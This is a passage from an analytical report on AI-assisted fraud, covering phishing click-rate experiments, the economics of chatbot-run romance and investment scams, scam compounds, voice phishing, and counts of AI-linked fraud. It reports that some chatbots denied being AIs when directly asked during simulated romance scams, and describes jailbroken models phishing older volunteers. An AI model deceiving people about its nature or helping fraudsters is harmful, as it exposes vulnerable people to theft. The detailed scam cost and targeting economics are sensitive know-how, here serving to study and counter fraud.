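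Czybik and colleagues suggest that the models handled long records badly. When a model had only a few facts, it repeated them and the email stayed close to the person's actual work, but with more material it paraphrased and drifted off the subject. The measurements only partly support this. Summaries of long records had fewer words in common with their sources, but the proportion of each summary that reached the final email was almost the same in all three groups, at 17 or 18 per cent. Another possibility is that people with long public records are often senior academics, who get so many unwanted conference invitations that they ignore them.

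*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 180 American workers, offers some support for the idea that detail can backfire. Participants gave details about their jobs, which GPT-4o used to write eight phishing emails to each of them. The least personal emails mentioned only the workplace, while the most personal could include the name of a colleague and a project they shared. Each of the three steps up in detail raised the odds that people said they would click by 28 per cent, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But details that were wrong, vague or unusual for an email from a colleague made people suspicious. The participants knew all the emails were fake, so their answers are a better guide to what seems convincing than to what they would do in a busy inbox.

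If the problem is poorly tailored messages, better models should help. In a small trial with volunteers, Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT wrote better summaries of people than the small models did.

### The spam filter

When the researchers tested the university's commercial spam filter on 3,949 emails, it flagged only one. The filter did not affect the click rates, because the university had set it to let the experiment's emails through.

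Czybik and colleagues attribute the result to the similarity between phishing and ordinary correspondence, whoever writes it, so it does not show that generated text is especially good at getting past filters. They also point out that the campaign reused the same sender names, so a filter that knew those names could have caught its emails easily. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues had more success with language models as detectors in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), although their main experiment was about attacks.

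### Twelve hours of work

The Braunschweig expert needed 11 hours and 40 minutes to write 100 emails. The software took about 45 seconds per email, so one graphics processor could produce 960 in 12 hours.

| In about 12 hours | Human expert | One graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored emails | 100 | 960 |
| Click rate | 24% | 10% |
| Clicks | 24 | 96 |

In the formula for total harm, the machine sends 9.6 times as many emails, and each is about 0.42 times as likely to work. It therefore gets about four times as many clicks, even though each email is less effective. The emails don't depend on one another, so ten processors could write 9,600 in the same time, while ten more experts would be much harder to find.

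This advantage disappears if the list is short. With 100 recipients, the expert gets 24 clicks and the machine 10. The machine would have to write to 240 people to match the expert, which would take three hours. A spy trying to get into one particular ministry may therefore still do better with a skilled writer, at least when the alternative is a small model.

Most fraudsters with 960 addresses would have sent everyone the same email rather than hire an expert to write to a tenth of them. In Braunschweig, the human-written generic email drew clicks from 4.7 per cent of recipients with public information. At that rate, 960 copies would draw about 45 clicks for almost no work. Tailoring by machine roughly doubles the number of clicks mass phishers get from generic emails.

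### An experiment in which AI matched the experts

Heiding and colleagues reached a different conclusion about quality. They recruited 101 people, mostly through flyers and mailing lists at universities, and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of email:

| Email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Adapted spam (control) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

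The human corrections took an average of 2 minutes and 41 seconds per email and made no detectable difference.

Heiding's result differs from Braunschweig's largely because the human experts wrote different kinds of email. In Braunschweig, the expert tailored every email to its recipient and won easily. Heiding's experts wrote one invitation to join a research project, broad enough to suit students and researchers in any subject, and sent it to the whole group with each recipient's name added. The AI emails drew on each person's own work, so Heiding's tie is between individually tailored AI emails and a well-aimed general email written by people.

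An error also affected 11 of the 24 human emails, in which the link covered a large block of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients (73 per cent) clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38 per cent). Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could be due to chance, but it shows how easily a result from such a small group can shift.

With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a true difference of 25 percentage points between AI and human experts. It is good evidence that AI-written and expert-written emails both beat the adapted spam, but weak evidence that they are equally effective.

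The models were also stronger than those used in Braunschweig. GPT-4o collected information about each participant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another leading model of 2024, wrote the emails. The information was accurate and sufficient for 88 per cent of participants. Participants had made it easier to find by stating their university and field of study when they signed up.

Recruitment probably explains much of the difference in overall click rates. Heiding's participants had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, in return for a $5 gift card or donation, so they had a reason to open an email about their research. The Braunschweig staff had just been warned about phishing. Even the adapted spam, which advertised a research workshop that charged a fee, drew clicks three times as often as the generic emails in Braunschweig. The 54 per cent rate is therefore a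 poor guide to how often strangers would click on a criminal's email.

Neither experiment compared a leading model with a person who tailored each email individually, so they don't show whether today's models match experts at that task. There is no strong reason to treat the 24 per cent from Czybik and colleagues' expert as an upper limit for more advanced models, as they do. One researcher with seven minutes per email is hardly the best possible, and newer models have already beaten champion debaters at persuading people in typed conversations.

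### The cost of a skilled writer

The result of the 12-hour comparison also depends on how fast the person works. Heiding and colleagues timed themselves on four targets and spent about 34 minutes on each, mostly gathering information. At that pace, a person would finish only 21 emails in 12 hours and get about 11 clicks, even with a click rate of 54 per cent.

Heiding and colleagues use average hourly wages of $34.55 for the United States and $2.25 for the world. At the American wage, the Braunschweig expert's 12 hours of work cost $415, or about $17 for each of the 24 clicks. The 960 generated emails cost $29 in total, or 30 cents a click. At the global wage, the expert's work costs $27, nearly as much as the generated emails, and a click costs $1.13.

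The saving is therefore largest where skilled labour is expensive, which affects whom fraudsters can afford to target. However, an experienced phishing researcher is unlikely to work for $2.25 an hour, and the calculation leaves out the time spent building the software, which Heiding and colleagues put at about 260 hours for their own system.

When the human writers are less skilled, a model can beat them on quality as well as cost. *Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study in which 99 students had 15 minutes to write up to four text messages each. About two dozen recipients ranked these alongside messages from GPT-4 and often found GPT-4's more convincing, particularly when they were about work. The students had practised phishing in class, but they were hurried amateurs writing for extra credit. Criminals vary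 at least as much in skill, and those who write badly, or in a language they barely know, have the most to gain from a model.

### Older volunteers

In 2025 Reuters and Heiding tested generated phishing emails on 108 older Americans who had volunteered for a study about emails. About 11 per cent clicked, according to the Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2025).

That is a share of people, and most of them received more than one email. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, give the underlying counts. They sent 268 emails, between one and three to each person, and 12 of the emails worked:

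clicks per person = 12 ÷ 108 = 11%

clicks per email = 12 ÷ 268 = 4.5%

According to the Reuters report, 5.8 per cent of the test emails that clients of the security company Proofpoint sent to their own employees succeeded. This is a rate per email, so it should be compared with the generated emails' rate of 4.5 per cent, which is slightly lower. Comparing it with the 11 per cent figure would wrongly make the generated emails look nearly twice as effective. Even the correct comparison is between office workers and retired volunteers, who may behave differently.

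The reporters used five chatbots to produce several dozen emails and chose the nine that seemed most likely to work. A criminal would probably do the same, but the result therefore reflects human judgement as well as the chatbots' writing. The test shows that generated phishing can fool older people, but because it included no human-written emails, it doesn't show whether generated phishing fools them more often than the messages they already receive.

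### Hoxhunt's figures from 2023 to 2025

Companies that sell security training have far more data than academics, though also an interest in alarming results. One of them, Hoxhunt, regularly sends test emails to its clients' employees. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) compares generated emails with those of its red team, the specialists who imitate attackers:

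| Date | Generated | Human-written | Generated compared with human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.9% | 4.2% | 31% lower |
| November 2024 | 2.1% | 2.3% | About 10% lower |
| March 2025 | 2.78% | 2.25% | 24% higher |

The click rate for generated emails was lower in 2025 than in 2023, although Hoxhunt presents its results as a 55 per cent improvement in AI. Osterman Research points out in *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) that AI overtook people because the click rate for human-written emails almost halved. Everyone in the tests had been through Hoxhunt's training, so they may have become better at recognising the kind of email its red team writes.

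The 2023 figures are a poor baseline. Hoxhunt sent four generated emails and four human-written ones to 53,127 people that year, according to Security Magazine. It gave ChatGPT a prompt for that test, while the later tests used an agent that Hoxhunt refined over time and that knew each recipient's role and country. Hoxhunt warns against comparing the rates directly. IBM got a similar early result, though. In its 2023 test, 14 per cent of people clicked on a human-written email and 11 per cent on one from ChatGPT, according to SecurityWeek's *AI Now Outsmarts Humans in Spear Phishing, Analysis Shows*.

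The change between November 2024 and March 2025 is more informative, because the rate for human-written emails barely changed while the rate for generated emails rose by about a third. This is some evidence that the agent improved. But part of its job was to rework emails that people had written, so its success is partly due to their work, and knowing each recipient's role may have helped it more than its prose did. Hoxhunt also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the agent as part of its training product. In March 2025, generated emails drew about 53 more clicks per 10,000 emails than human-written ones.

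### Why a click is not a loss

Researchers measure clicks because they can count them without hurting anyone. In a real attack, the person who clicks usually has to do something else, such as enter a password, give card details or approve a payment. The fraudster then has to turn that into money before the victim, an employer or a bank intervenes. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired doctor who clicked in the Reuters test, had entered his card details in a real scam the previous Christmas, but his bank blocked the $200 charge.

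Heiding and colleagues express the expected income from one email as a product:

expected income = chance of a click × chance that a click leads to a payoff × size of the payoff

They found no credible estimate in phishing research of the share of clicks that produce a victim, so they borrowed one from marketing, where companies record how many website visitors buy something. That rate ranges from 0.6 per cent for property to 7.9 per cent for food and drink, with a median of 2.35 per cent. At these rates, the 96 clicks in the 12-hour comparison would produce between about one and eight victims. This 13-fold uncertainty about what happens after a click is much larger than any difference between human-written and generated emails in these experiments.

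The chance that a click leads to a stolen password may also depend on the email. Someone who clicks on a password notice already expects to type in a password, while someone who clicks on a conference invitation out of curiosity may leave as soon as the page asks for one. If so, a tailored invitation could get twice as many clicks as a password notice and still collect fewer passwords. None of these experiments can rule this out, because their links led to an explanation or a survey instead of a fake login page.

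For an attacker who needs only one way into an organisation, the average click rate is the wrong measure altogether. If recipients decide independently, then:

chance of at least one click = 1 − (1 − click rate)^(number of recipients)

With 20 recipients, a click rate of 4 per cent gives a 56 per cent chance of at least one click, and a rate of 10 per cent gives an 88 per cent chance. With 100 recipients, even the lower rate gives a 98 per cent chance, so tailoring the emails adds almost nothing. Tailoring most helps an attacker who needs only one click when the target is a small organisation, or the few people in a large one who have access to something valuable.

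Click rates don't measure whether people report or delete the phishing emails they don't click. In the survey of American workers, those who would not have clicked were less likely to choose reporting, and more likely to choose deletion, as the emails became more personal. Reporting gives the security team a chance to warn other employees and block the sender, so fewer reports could give an attack more time to reach someone else.

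## How cheap conversation changes whom fraudsters can afford to target

Romance and investment scams take much more work than sending an email. In a romance scam, the fraudster pretends to love the victim and then asks for money. In an investment scam, the fraudster persuades the victim to put money into a fake scheme. Either can take weeks of messages, and much of the effort goes to people who never pay. If a chatbot can hold these conversations with little human effort, fraudsters can pursue people they would once have ignored.

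### Why an implausible email can make sense

Many people have received an email offering a share of a stolen Nigerian fortune. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) found that 51 per cent of the scam emails collected on one website named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 per cent named other West African countries. By then so many people associated Nigeria with scams that naming almost any other country would have drawn more replies.

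Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that fraudsters don't want more replies. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes labour. Someone who writes back for two weeks and then realises it is a scam wastes more of the fraudster's time than someone who deletes the first email. A ridiculous story puts off nearly everyone who would see through it later, so those who still reply are the most likely to pay.

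In this model, pursuing a person is worthwhile only if:

chance of success × gain > cost of pursuing them

The fraudster has to estimate the chance of success from clues such as where the person lives and works. Mistakes matter most when potential victims are rare. In one of Herley's examples, a success brings in nine times what a failure costs. If 10 per cent of people are potential victims, the most profitable strategy catches 82 per cent of them. If only 1 per cent are, it catches 34 per cent, because finding the rest would waste too much effort on people who won't pay. A tenfold fall in potential victims therefore cuts the number of actual victims about 24-fold.

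### When a conversation costs 20 cents

Suppose, with invented figures, that a successful fraud brings in $1,000. If a human operator costs $20 per target, a person is worth pursuing only if the chance of success is above 2 per cent. If a chatbot costs $0.20 per target, the threshold falls to 0.02 per cent, or one in 5,000.

The lower threshold changes which opening message is best:

| Invented figures, per million messages sent | Implausible opening | Plausible opening |
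|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 10,000 |
| People who eventually pay | 10 | 50 |
| Income | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit with human operators | $8,000 | −$150,000 |
| Profit with chatbots | $9,980 | $48,000 |

A fraudster who uses human operators loses a lot of money on the plausible message, because 9,950 people reply and never pay. With chatbots, the plausible message is more profitable than the alternative and produces five times as many victims.

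Smaller sums also become worth stealing. If 2 per cent of attempts succeed, a fraudster has to take more than $1,000 from each victim to make a profit when a human runs the conversation, but only more than $10 when a chatbot does. Having little money would then protect people much less.

A threshold 100 times lower can produce far less than a hundredfold increase in victims, because the people who become worth pursuing are less likely to pay than those who already were. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 5 per cent chance of paying, and another 100,000 each have a 0.1 per cent chance. Fraudsters relying on human operators would pursue only the first group and find about 50 victims. Fraudsters using chatbots would pursue both groups, which is 101 times as many people, and find about 150 victims, three times as many.

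Cheap conversation also makes fraud less risky for beginners. Herley calculates that if each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds, a fraudster with $10,000 has about a 60 per cent chance of running out of money before the first success. At 20 cents an attempt, the same budget covers 50,000 attempts and almost guarantees a success. Scam-baiters, who waste fraudsters' time by keeping them talking, would also do much less damage at that price.

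Twenty cents is a plausible price for a fairly short exchange. A model has to reprocess the earlier conversation for each reply. If that averages 5,000 tokens, 200 replies use a million input tokens, which cost $0.20 on OpenAI's cheapest model after its price cut in 2026. A romance scam with 2,000 replies would cost about $2, or more on a leading model.

### Schneier's argument

Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's reasoning to chatbots a few months after ChatGPT came out. They argued that experiments on whether ChatGPT writes better phishing emails miss the main risk, because the limit on scams is the work of persuading the people who reply. A subtle, flexible fraudster can fool many more people than one with an absurd story, and one person with a laptop could run thousands of scams at once. Schneier and Raghavan even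 expected that models' tendency to make things up would help scammers, since a con artist has to improvise.

In Complex Systems' *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar says that people who felt safe because they would never fall for the Nigerian prince scam should now expect more sophisticated attempts.

Flexibility also matters in Herley's model because a fraudster who specialises in one story misses everyone who would have believed another. In one example, dividing the same potential victims among 20 separate kinds of fraud cuts the number caught 17-fold. A chatbot that adapted its story to each person could catch some of the people a specialist misses. Human fraudsters already vary their stories, though. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment, gambling and fake police schemes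 at the same time, and often combined them.

### Inside the scam compounds

Schneier and Raghavan assume that conversation is the main cost of these frauds. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues tested this in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) by interviewing 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The operations specialise in "romance baiting", in which a worker befriends or courts a stranger for weeks or months before a senior colleague steers the victim to a fake cryptocurrency platform.

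In one division in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the about 300 staff worked on finding targets and talking to them. This supports the assumption, although it is only one division and the figure measures staff rather than costs. Workers also screened people much as Herley's model predicts, asking early about jobs, family and investments and dropping anyone who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply.

From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues also asked insiders about AI. All 34 interviewees reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Some operations were trying out systems that let one worker handle several chats at once. Nobody described a chatbot that ran the whole trust-building stage alone.

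OpenAI found a more automated operation, also probably in Cambodia, which it called "Date Bait". Advertisements led Indonesian men to a chatbot that posed as the receptionist of a dating agency. The men then moved to Telegram, where human staff and software talked to them and demanded payments. The operators' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

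### A week of texting

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot could build trust over a longer period. They asked 22 volunteers to text two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought that the study was about how people form relationships online and that both partners were human. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was software that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and had an invented life story. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

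| | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust score, from 1 to 5 | 3.31 | 3.78 |
| Volunteers who agreed to install the app | 18% | 46% |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks because the percentages represent only four and ten of the 22 volunteers, and the two partners asked for different things. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that the human recommended a game, while the AI asked volunteers to try an app it claimed to have written. Some volunteers may have tried the app as a favour to a friend. The researchers used different requests to avoid suspicion, but they could have swapped the apps for half the volunteers to separate the effect of the request from that of the partner.

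The trust scores are better evidence that the AI did well, though the human partners had far less practice than real scammers. Volunteers also sent the AI between 70 and 80 per cent of their messages. Greenberg reports that only one worked out unaided that a partner was a chatbot. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was a chatbot, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it, so the clues were apparently there but people hadn't been looking for them.

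Schneier's argument doesn't require chatbots to outperform people. In the invented example, a chatbot half as persuasive as a human operator would still cost far less per victim. But the volunteers in the experiment had agreed to keep talking for a week, and installing an app is a much smaller step than handing over savings. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many strangers would keep replying to a chatbot after the first message, or how many would pay.

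Asking a suspected scammer whether they are an AI does not reliably reveal a chatbot. In retests that the researchers confirmed in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies never disclosed that it was an AI. Claude Opus 5 claimed not to be an AI when asked directly, but disclosed that it was one when told that using AI to deceive people was unethical. Anthropic told Greenberg that the original study used a model it no longer offers, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97 per cent of the company's own simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this figure probably covers complete scams, including the request for money, while most of the earlier conversation looks like ordinary friendship.

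### Phone calls

A human caller can talk to only one person at a time, so phone fraud has been harder to expand than email fraud. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built ViKing, a voice phishing ("vishing") system that combined GPT-4 with speech recognition and a synthetic voice. They paid 240 people to play a secretary at an invented company, with invented passwords and other secrets to protect. Each person took three calls from ViKing, one of which tried to obtain a secret.

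ViKing got 52 per cent of participants to disclose the secret. The rate was 77 per cent among people given no warning and 33 per cent among those given the strongest warning, who were told that phone fraudsters had targeted the company before. Of the 116 people who didn't disclose the secret, 48 put the caller off without making any accusation, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email.

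Each success cost $0.50 to $1.16, depending on the warning, which implies about 39 cents a call. At that price, a fraud that gained $1,000 from each victim would break even with one success in about 2,600 calls. But the participants had nothing of their own to lose, so real success rates could be much lower. The researchers also didn't test human callers, so the results don't show whether the AI was more or less persuasive than a person.

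Other research on AI calls leaves similar gaps. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) found that AI agents could carry out the practical steps of common phone scams, but did not test whether they could persuade a victim to cooperate. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that earlier studies focused on success rates, safeguards and cost rather than on how people judge whether a voice is real. Figueiredo and colleagues did ask participants about realism after the calls, and 68 per cent said their calls had seemed realistic.

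### Languages the fraudster doesn't speak

A fraudster in Cambodia who wanted victims in Italy used to need someone who could write good Italian. The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed used ChatGPT to write to people in Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and Cantonese. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), most scammers' requests to ChatGPT were for fairly simple tasks such as translation.

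Some operations translated more than individual messages. One invited people to WhatsApp groups where half a dozen accounts discussed their investments. The fraudsters controlled all of these accounts and translated the discussion from Chinese all at once, so a newcomer saw what looked like a group of successful traders.

Free translation software existed long before chatbots, so chatbots should be compared with that software, which writes stiffer prose. A chatbot can also write in the style of a lawyer or an affectionate girlfriend, which probably makes the messages more convincing, but none of this research measured how many more people fall victim as a result. The largest change is likely to be in languages that few fraudsters speak. In Herley's model, better translation lowers the cost of pursuing people who speak those languages and adds them to the pool of potential victims.

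Translation also makes it easier for supervisors to manage workers who don't speak their language. In the Date Bait operation, Chinese-speaking supervisors used ChatGPT to communicate with Indonesian-speaking staff. A compound can therefore recruit, or traffic, workers from more countries.

### Finding victims and moving money

Fraudsters still have to find people to talk to. OpenAI concluded that targeted advertisements were a key reason people engaged with Date Bait, and that how a scam reaches people matters however much AI it uses. Suppose fraudsters spend $2 on advertising for each target who replies. The cost per target then rises from $20 to $22 with a human operator, and from $0.20 to $2.20 with a chatbot. The human operator now costs 10 times as much as the chatbot, down from 100 times. Political campaigns that use chatbots also have to find people to talk to.

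Platforms can make scams take more work by closing accounts. After WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups, the operators told people that a competitor had falsely reported them. OpenAI notes that large scam centres usually try to start again after a disruption, so bans slow them down but may not stop them. Still, a single ban can end many conversations on which scammers have already spent time.

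The insiders also said that experienced staff handle the final stage, when the victim pays. A mistake there can waste weeks of work. Suppose 1 per cent of targets reach this stage and each takes $50 of skilled labour. That adds $0.50 to the average cost per target, raising the chatbot's total from $0.20 to $0.70 and the break-even chance of success from 0.02 to 0.07 per cent. This is still far below the human operator's 2 per cent. The extra cost could be much higher if the chatbot passed on many people who then refused to pay, the problem that the implausible email solved.

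The fraudster then has to move the money before a bank blocks it. Herley points out that criminals may steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts they must recruit "mules", who pass stolen money through their own accounts. If moving a payment costs $50 whatever its size, stealing $40 is never profitable, however cheap the conversation. This cost limits how small a sum fraudsters can profitably target. A shortage of mules could also limit the total they steal, even if chatbots brought them many more victims.

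### Forced labour

Many existing operations probably spend less than $20 per target on human labour. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to models. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, told Greenberg that some compounds also collect ransoms for their workers. These compounds would lose that income if they replaced the workers with chatbots.

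Suppose a compound spends $300 a month on a captive worker who handles 300 targets, or $1 per target. A chatbot that costs 20 cents per target is then five times cheaper rather than 100 times, before the cost of building and maintaining the software. But the price of using models has fallen since the interviews ended in 2025, so automation may already be cheaper overall for some operations, especially those that would have to pay workers a normal wage.

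For now, scam operations use both AI and forced labour. OpenAI found that the Cambodian network that ran several kinds of scam used ChatGPT for romantic messages and for records of workers' debts and fines. Some of its users mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts in their conversations.

Erin West, a former California prosecutor who leads an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that automation could free operators from housing, feeding and guarding large numbers of people. That could reduce trafficking, but it would also make the operations harder to find, because investigators now get much of their information from the compounds, and a group that relied on chatbots could work from a two-bedroom apartment.

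## Generated fraud in records of real attacks

Researchers who run a phishing experiment know which messages a model wrote, but in a real fraud usually only the fraudster knows. So records of real attacks rarely show whether a chatbot was involved, though they do include actual losses, which experiments leave out.

### The attribution problem

Neither the victim nor a spam filter has any record of how a message was written. The fraudster may have typed it, copied it from an old template, translated it with software or asked a chatbot for it. Many messages probably have a mixed origin, for example when a person drafts in Chinese, a model translates and a colleague edits the result.

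In 2024 Netcraft found signs of model-written text in product descriptions on fraudulent online shops. But fraudsters can remove such signs. OpenAI found that operations probably based in Cambodia had told ChatGPT to leave out em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. Counting these signs therefore mostly identifies careless users, and the count can fall even as more fraudsters use chatbots.

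Other records cover different parts of the fraud. An AI company has the fraudster's requests but usually doesn't know whether anyone paid, while a bank has a record of the payment but not of the conversation that led to it.

### Using emails from before ChatGPT

Researchers can estimate the share of generated messages in a large collection without being certain about any single message. Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) did this in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, using hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails that the security company Barracuda caught between February 2022 and April 2025. The team came from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda.

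Software that detects generated text makes mistakes in both directions, so the researchers needed emails whose origin they knew. They assumed that people had written nearly all the emails sent before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Any of these that a detector flagged was a false alarm. They also had models write emails, to see how many the detectors would catch. With both error rates, it is possible to correct the share of emails that a detector flags:

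true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector flags 2 per cent of the old emails and 80 per cent of known generated emails. If it flags 41 per cent of this month's emails, the true share of generated emails is (41 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 50 per cent. A detector with few false alarms will usually flag too few emails.

Hao and colleagues tried three detectors, and all three showed a steady rise in model-written messages after ChatGPT's release. Using the most precise one, they estimated that models had written at least 51 per cent of spam and 14 per cent of business email compromise messages by April 2025.

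The main weakness is that the false alarm rate comes from 2022. If people have since begun to write more like chatbots, the detector will flag more human emails. The collection also leaves out whatever Barracuda's filters missed. Spam includes a lot of unwanted advertising, so the 51 per cent figure is not the share of fraud that involves AI.

The generated emails were more formal than the human ones and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but were no more urgent in tone, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Some were reworded versions of the same message, which suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters and drew the most clicks. Hao concludes in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) that attackers mainly use AI to improve their emails, without changing their strategies.

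Business email compromise may have a lower share because it involves fewer messages and larger sums, so cheaper writing saves little.

### A sudden rise in December 2025

Later figures from security companies are hard to reconcile with these. Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report 2026* (2026) puts AI-generated emails at 1 to 4 per cent of reported threats for most of 2025, then 56 per cent in December and 40 per cent in January 2026. Yet the software company Kaseya said AI-generated phishing had become "the baseline" in 2025, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026).

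Barracuda measured emails that its systems caught, while Hoxhunt measured emails that got past filters and that employees then reported. Their methods also differed. According to SC Media's *AI phishing, malicious SVGs continues after surge over holidays* (2026), Hoxhunt looked for signs such as descriptive comments in an email's code, emojis next to the action the reader should take, and overly polished language. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for two plain sentences may leave none of these signs, and a person imitating a bank may use overly polished language without a chatbot's help.

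A rise from under 5 per cent to 56 per cent in one month seems too fast for thousands of fraudsters to have changed their habits separately. A few large campaigns or one popular new tool could more easily explain it. The most common theme was an offer of a free product or reward, which is a simple kind of fraud. Hoxhunt had not seen more advanced methods, such as automated spear phishing, on a mass scale.

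Hoxhunt also found emails with a placeholder where the name of the victim's company should have been. These mistakes did not become rarer in 2025, which Hoxhunt takes as a sign that AI-generated phishing was still not reliably personalised. But bulk mailing software can make the same mistake without any AI, so this is weak evidence about models.

### The FBI's first count of AI-related complaints

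The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims of online crime, mostly in the United States. It counted complaints related to AI for the first time in 2025. It received 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*. They made up 2.2 per cent of all complaints and about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

| Type of crime | Complaints that mention AI | Share of complaints | Losses in those complaints | Share of losses |
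|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 | 2.7% | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10 million | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it mentions AI. A victim who took a chatbot for a person has no reason to mention AI, so the count must miss many cases. The FBI suggests that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how much AI may have been involved.

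Complaints about business email compromise give a rough idea of how many cases the rule could miss. Hao and colleagues found that models wrote 14 per cent of such emails. If the same share applied to the emails behind the complaints, the FBI should have counted about 3,470 complaints as AI-related. It counted 135, or about one in 26 of those expected. The comparison is loose, because most fraudulent emails fail and those that succeed may be more or less likely to come from a model.

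The rule can also overcount. Someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme might mention AI even if people wrote every message, and a victim may wrongly suspect AI. The figure also covers more than chatbots, including videos that imitate celebrities and "distress" calls, in which a scammer uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble. The distress calls cost victims more than $5 million.

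The news site SecureWorld calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right for losses from frauds in which criminals used AI in some way. But AI may have caused less than $893 million of losses, because many of the same criminals would have stolen the money without it. The count can include the whole loss from a message that would have worked anyway, even if the fraudster only used a chatbot to correct its grammar.

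Complaints that mention AI involved average losses of about $40,000, roughly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints, but this does not show that AI makes fraud more profitable. Much of the gap arises because investment fraud, where losses are large with or without AI, makes up a larger share of complaints that mention AI. Within investment fraud, the average loss was $145,000 for complaints that mention AI and $118,500 for all complaints. People who lose more may also investigate more and write longer complaints, which would make them more likely to mention AI.

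The Consumer Federation of America put the true cost of online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148 billion, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both estimates are about seven times the FBI's figures, so the AI share is still about 4 per cent. Scaling up the FBI's figures in this way allows for victims who never contacted the FBI, but not for those who did and didn't mention AI.

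### Fraud cases from OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies can sometimes establish that a fraudster used a chatbot when victims and filters can't, because the companies have the fraudster's requests. Their threat reports cover influence operations and also describe fraud in some detail.

In an operation OpenAI named "False Witness", fraudsters probably based in Cambodia targeted people who had already lost money to a scam. They invented at least six law firms that offered to recover the money and then asked for upfront fees. They most often used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their targets, sometimes in the style of a lawyer. They also used it to make fake bar association membership cards. One of their websites posed as the FBI's complaint centre. The FBI has publicly warned about the scam, so there is evidence of it outside OpenAI's records.

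Anthropic (2025) described a romance scam bot, a card fraud store and services for creating false identities, all using AI. The Telegram bot had more than 10,000 monthly users and advertised Claude as a model with high emotional intelligence, according to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*. It helped non-native English speakers write flattering messages to targets in the United States, Japan and South Korea. The 10,000 figure counts the bot's users, not victims, and the number who paid is unknown.

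These cases are good evidence of how fraudsters use chatbots, but much weaker evidence of how much money the chatbots bring in. OpenAI thinks that the Date Bait dating scam probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, but its main source is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and scam centre staff may exaggerate their results to please their supervisors. OpenAI could not establish the total losses caused by the Cambodian network that ran several kinds of scam at once.

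As with influence operations, the reports cover only the groups that the companies caught. OpenAI (2025) had reported more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of misuse, including scams and fraud. OpenAI generally found that fraudsters fit AI into existing schemes. This finding would be easier to interpret if the reports also showed how much the same groups earned before they had chatbots.

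### The EvilTokens phishing service

EvilTokens is a phishing service that criminals can rent. It tricks people into entering a code on a genuine Microsoft login page, which gives the attacker access to their accounts without a stolen password. It also gets around multi-factor authentication, the extra check that many organisations require at login.

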